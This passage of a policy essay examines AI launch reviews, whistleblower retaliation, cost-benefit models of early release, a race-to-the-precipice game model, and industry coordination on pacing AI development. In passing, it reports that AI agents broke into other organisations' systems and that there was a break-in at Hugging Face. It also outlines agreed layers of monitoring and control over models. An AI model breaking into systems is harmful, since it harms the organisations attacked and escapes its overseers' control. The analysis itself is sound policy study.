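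Beiermeister's objection is a good test case because adult mode was probably legal for adults and was far below SB 53's threshold. A general worry that erotic chatbots are bad for people would probably be too vague to count as a specific danger. A warning based on the age check's error rate would be much stronger, since it would identify the fault, the people at risk and roughly how many. The number of minors affected would also make the danger substantial. It isn't public whether Beiermeister had such figures when she objected.

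She would still have to connect her objection to her dismissal, and OpenAI could still point to its allegation of discrimination. But the bill would forbid companies from using contracts signed before a dispute arises to send it to private arbitration, where a hired decision-maker hears the case out of public view. That could matter a lot in a dispute like hers, where outsiders have two opposing statements and almost no documents.

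### What happens to named whistleblowers

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is the best-known study of the subject. It examined 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and found that employees had exposed about 17 percent of them. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had had their responsibilities significantly changed.

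The 82 percent figure is a poor estimate of the chance that a reviewer who objects to a launch will lose their job. Seventeen percent of the 216 cases is at most 37, and the named employees are only some of those. The employees themselves alleged the retaliation, and the study doesn't show how many would have left anyway. All the cases were also major frauds that became public, so the sample leaves out employees whose managers listened.

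Surveys of whole workforces find lower rates. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed government staff for *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought others knew it was them said they had faced threats or reprisals. Government staff have stronger job protection than most people at technology companies, so the rate at an AI company could well be higher. Neither study covers reviewers who object to a launch, and the risk for them is unknown.

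Dyck and colleagues also found that money affects whether employees expose fraud. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies often bill the government, and a federal law lets people who expose false claims against the government collect a share of the money it recovers. That share can be large enough to make up for a lost career. None of the four laws in the table offers such a reward, so even a reviewer who wins a retaliation case may recover little more than the pay and position they would have had by keeping quiet.

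## Weighing speed against caution under competition

Many people in these disputes blame competition. Coxon said that researchers carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and Carrier's lawyers say OpenAI hurried GPT-4o out to beat Google by a day. The argument that competition weakens launch reviews has four premises:

1. A company gains by launching before its rivals.
2. It loses money, customers or staff while it waits.
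3. If the product does harm, the company pays for only part of it.
4. The people who review the launch answer to people who gain from it.

If all four premises are true, companies will sometimes launch products that do more harm than good, and their reviewers will find it hard to stop them. The third premise matters most, because a company that paid for all the harm it caused would have a reason to wait whenever the harm outweighed the gain, however much it wanted to be first.

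### What an early launch is worth

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the usual evidence for the first two premises. The New York Times reported that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" and moved teams from research and other departments onto AI. An anonymous former employee said that Google then took "shortcuts", according to Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. By this account, some staff wanted to examine the data behind Bard, Google's first chatbot, but were told that Google had to get to market "because we are losing to ChatGPT". Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

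The code red shows that executives thought being late would hurt Google badly, but they may have been wrong about how badly. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* described leads in AI as "fickle and short-lived". Google was ahead in 2025, then Anthropic was, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI looked ready to overtake both. A month's head start is worth less if a rival takes the lead the month after. Google's most powerful new model was running months late that summer, yet the company's cloud revenue had grown by 82 percent. The hurry also did harm, according to a DeepMind employee who told Axios that Google had neglected AI that writes software while it raced to defend its search engine from ChatGPT.

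Investors don't always punish a delay. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). One morning's price is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had dipped below its $83 offer price the week before. In September, Altman said OpenAI would postpone its own stock market launch until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it could afford to postpone.

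The first two premises are therefore true of some launches and exaggerated for others. A reviewer who hears that the company can't wait should ask how much it would lose by waiting a month and where that figure comes from.

### Who pays for the harm

Suppose that launching a month early gains a company $200 million but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a $20 billion harm, such as a wave of cyberattacks. The expected cost of launching early is 2 percent of $20 billion, or $400 million. If the company bears a quarter of the harm, its own expected cost is $100 million, which is less than the gain, so it launches early. If it bears all of the harm, it expects a net loss of $200 million from launching early, so it waits. It breaks even if it bears half.

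In general, if the gain is *G*, the added chance of harm is *p*, the size of the harm is *H* and the company's share of the harm is *s*, the company ships when *G* is greater than *s* × *p* × *H*. That means it ships when its share is below *G* / (*p* × *H*), a threshold that doubles if the estimate of *p* is halved.

| Added chance of the harm | Expected harm | Share above which the company waits |
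|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $200 million | 100% |
| 2 percentage points | $400 million | 50% |
| 4 percentage points | $800 million | 25% |

If the product team persuades the executives that launching now adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster instead of 2, the financial reason to wait disappears, even at a company that would pay for all the damage. Nobody can measure that difference for a disaster that has never happened. A dispute about the launch therefore easily becomes a dispute about the number, so before a launch is near, the company should decide who will settle that dispute.

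Liability raises the company's share of the loss by making it compensate the people it harms, but rarely to the full amount. Victims may be unable to prove which product was responsible, and a company can't pay more than it has. If the company in this example is worth $5 billion, it can lose at most a quarter of the $20 billion, whatever a court orders, and an early launch is still profitable.

Insurance can raise or lower the share of a launch's risk that the company pays for. An insurer that covers most of the liability for a fixed annual premium makes an early launch cheaper for the company. But if the insurer reads the safety review and charges more for an early launch, the company pays for the extra risk in advance. This also gives someone outside the company a financial reason to take the reviewers' memo seriously.

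Damage to the company's reputation can cost it money even without a court order. If our company would pay for a quarter of the harm and also lose $5 billion in future business, the lost business adds $100 million to its expected cost and brings it exactly to the tipping point. The company loses that business only if customers find out what happened, know whose product caused it and can switch to a competitor.

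The calculation so far omits users' gains from an early launch. If a month's earlier access is worth $250 million to them beyond what they pay, the total benefit is $450 million. That is more than the expected harm, but a company that had to bear all the harm would wait when it should launch. Users' gains from some products could be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

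### What the reviewer is asked to count

A source told Fox Business that Google staff who wanted promotion had to launch products smoothly, and that improving an existing product counted for less. Reviewers could ask a product team to run a test, but the team could refuse because the two groups had different bosses.

The same person also said that the focus of the risk assessment had shifted from how a model might affect users to what risk it posed to Google's business. In our example, a reviewer assessing the effect on users reports an expected harm of $400 million, while one assessing the risk to the business reports $100 million. The second reviewer can be honest, careful and free from pressure and still recommend the launch, because the form leaves out three quarters of the harm. This is one anonymous person's account, and Google disputes it. Anyone can check which kind of harm their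 own company's form covers, and a sound review should give both figures.

### When several companies race

The calculation above involves one company that escapes part of the cost. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that a race can produce danger even if nobody escapes it. Their model of a race to build the first powerful AI works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
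2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e*, for "enmity", measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad to them as a disaster.

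Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

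Adding rivals lowers *s* because a team with many rivals would probably lose anyway and so risks little by cutting precautions. The table shows values calculated from the model's formulas for a race in which *μ* is 1, so the largest possible gap in capability matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
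|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

*Chance that the race ends in disaster.*

Adding rivals makes every case in the table worse, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams cut precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

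Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to gamble that a team without this information lacks. If this result carries over to real companies, even a rumour about a rival's launch date can be harmful on its own.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, while AI companies overtake each other several times a year and can correct a product after launch. Precautions in the model only slow a team down, although in practice a more reliable product may sell better. The model also has no customers, courts or regulators. Armstrong and colleagues called it simple and suggested refinements, such as letting the level of enmity vary between teams. Unlike the calculation about shares of the harm, the model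 does explain how a company whose leaders sincerely fear a disaster could still cut its precautions.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Two AI companies have safety rules that take competition into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

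The condition about overall risk gets easier to meet once a rival has behaved badly. Suppose attackers can already use a rival's product, so that our company's early launch adds only half a percentage point to the chance of the $20 billion harm. The expected harm is now $100 million, and even a company that counted all of it would ship for a gain of $200 million. This reasoning is valid for one company, but the rival's executives can reason the same way about ours. The whole danger would recede if both companies waited, but neither will wait if each assumes the other won't. The public admission is the most useful condition because outsiders, and OpenAI's own reviewers, would learn from it that companies had begun to give up caution in response to each other.

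Anthropic went further in February 2026 with a new version of its scaling policy, the company's safety framework. The earlier version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

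Anthropic called this a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected this conflict with its rivals, though it conceded that the situation "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition: it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the strongest security measures were impossible for one company to achieve. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticized the company for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

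Anthropic's new policy commits it to following the stricter recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction, since OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival is careless. Anthropic's version is better for safety, but it has no effect until someone can verify what the rivals are doing. Meanwhile, Anthropic's risk reports have to address the gaps between its safeguards and the recommendations, so a reviewer there can at least point to a published list of what is missing.

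### What competition doesn't explain

Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to explain this to the companies they had turned down. He claimed that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes had a similar effect. Anthropic also credits its first scaling policy, from 2023, with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within a few months. The timing is consistent with that claim, but governments were also asking for safety promises that year, and Amodei has an obvious interest in this account.

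Customers punish failures they can see. In February 2024, Google had to switch off the Gemini chatbot's image generator after a public backlash over the people it depicted, and a senior vice president promised "extensive testing" before it returned. Google lost at least part of what it had gained by hurrying. Anyone could spot that fault by typing a request, but customers are much less likely to notice a fault that is rare or hurts somebody else. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the US Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with aviation in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026): "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." OpenAI reportedly sought money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion after a summer in which its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which suggests that he is right about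 investors. Axios reported that many business customers were worried mainly about the cost of AI.

A company may also launch early because it believes that is safer, which is the argument for iterative deployment. Suppose the company in our example releases the product to 1 percent of its users for the month. If the chance of harm is proportional to the number of users, the expected harm falls from $400 million to $4 million. If the company keeps even a tenth of its $200 million gain, a small launch is better than waiting, even if the company must pay for all the harm. The company also learns about faults that no test had found. Frequent small releases give reviewers less new behaviour to examine each time than one large release would.

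Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show the faults that matter now. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Some faults do appear only once a product exists, but that is a stronger reason to build the product than to sell it.

The case is much weaker if a single user could cause the whole $20 billion harm and thousands of people want to, since even 1 percent of users would probably include one of them. The case also doesn't cover dangers that arise before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. A company that is just in a hurry will make the same argument as one that believes it. A reviewer can tell them apart by asking how many failures would stop the release from expanding, because a company that means to learn from the first 1 percent should have an answer.

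Some flaws in the review process have nothing to do with competition. Fox Business' source said that Google had assigned reviews through an online form with no alerts and usually no deadline, so a request could sit with someone who was out of the office. Some reviewers had no technical background. Google could have fixed all of this without delaying a product. Delays also don't always come from caution. Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees told Axios that poor morale, caused partly by a contract with the Pentagon, was contributing to late models. Google disputed this and said that fewer of its AI staff were leaving than a year before.

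The best evidence that competition isn't the only reason organizations dismiss safety objections comes from government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sells nothing and has no rival, yet many of its staff feared reprisals for objecting, and NASA's managers dismissed dissent over Starliner. Competition can make it harder to listen to a reviewer, but people in authority also ignore objections because they dislike them or have already made a promise to someone else. To attribute a particular launch to competitive pressure, an outsider needs more specific evidence, such as a launch date that moved after a rival announced its own.

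### Slowing down together

If each company would wait only if the others did, the companies need a way to wait together. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, staff of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171.

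The signatories asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown, which probably made the statement easier to sign. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. These people set the pace at their own companies, so their signatures are good evidence that insiders believe the competitive argument. The signatures are weaker evidence that the argument is true, since executives may prefer to blame a race rather than their own decisions. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

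On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. He proposed that companies admit embedded assessors, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt development. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Berkowitz also reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

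The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race driven by commercial incentives was dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A joint slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead, so endorsements from companies that were behind are more telling than Amodei's own, although a social media post does not commit them to anything.

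The next step came on September 29, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control they agreed that developers should set up:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release.
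- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that does the same.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reported.

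The accord mostly addresses the fourth premise. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would give reviewers someone to report to who doesn't gain from the launch. The accord does little about the other three premises, because a company still profits from being early, loses by waiting and bears only part of the harm. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a launch to wait until a problem is fixed.

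A pact that delayed launches could violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they supply. Customers could argue that six companies agreeing to release better models later are limiting supply, even if the motive is safety. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted an antitrust waiver from the United States, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observed that Europe had nobody to ask for one. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. They can both be right, because a company can test its own model for another month without permission but may need permission to promise its rivals that it will do so.

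A law would largely avoid this difficulty, because companies that obey the same rule haven't made a bargain with each other. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next. He suggested 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own. The company may have started with a short period because the rule is new, but the difference of at least 46 days also roughly shows how much longer it would be willing to wait if its rivals had to wait too.
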